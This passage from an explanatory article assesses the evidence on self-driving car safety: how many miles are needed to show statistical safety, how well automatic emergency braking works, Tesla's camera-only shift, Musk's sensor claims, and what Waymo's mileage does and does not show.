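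Mobileye's *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* calculates that demonstrating a more ambitious target, a car a thousand times safer than a human driver, would take 30 billion miles. *Certified Control* (2021) adds that the statistical evidence stops being valid once the developer changes the software. A small change probably doesn't make all the earlier miles worthless, but the developer would replace the software many times during a comparison that took a fleet 29 years.

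All of these distances are for measuring the safety of a single fleet. To detect a 10% difference in fatal crashes between two sets of sensors, each fleet would need to have 1,400 fatal crashes. At the 2023 rate for human-driven vehicles, that would take about 78 billion miles per fleet, and safer cars would need to drive further to reach the same number.

### Four common claims

*AEB cuts rear-end crashes by about half.* Strong evidence supports this. PARTS got almost the same result with two different methods, and differences between drivers probably don't explain most of the reduction. The claim applies to cars with a driver and to crashes into the vehicle ahead.

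Only limited evidence supports the claim that Tesla's automatic braking did not get worse when the company removed radar. The camera-only Model 3 did well in track tests, but those tests could not isolate the effect of removing radar, and nobody has published a comparison of crash rates before and after the change. Even if the claim is true, it does not show that cameras are enough for a robotaxi.

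Musk's claim that lidar and radar make cars less safe, in the post that Electrek reproduced, has little support as a general rule. An extra sensor can make detection worse, but Park and colleagues largely fixed the problem by retraining the software, and GM's fusion AEB probably did better than its camera-only AEB. Musk's 2021 remark about high-resolution radar also contradicts the claim.

Waymo's 200 million miles are good evidence that a car with cameras, radar and lidar can be much safer than human drivers. Waymo says they also make clear that driverless cars need more than cameras to operate safely at scale. That is plausible, given the physical limits of cameras, but establishing it would also require evidence that camera-only cars cannot do as well, and Waymo's own fleet provides none. Tesla's camera-only driverless cars could eventually support or refute the claim, but their 3.1 million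 miles are far too few.
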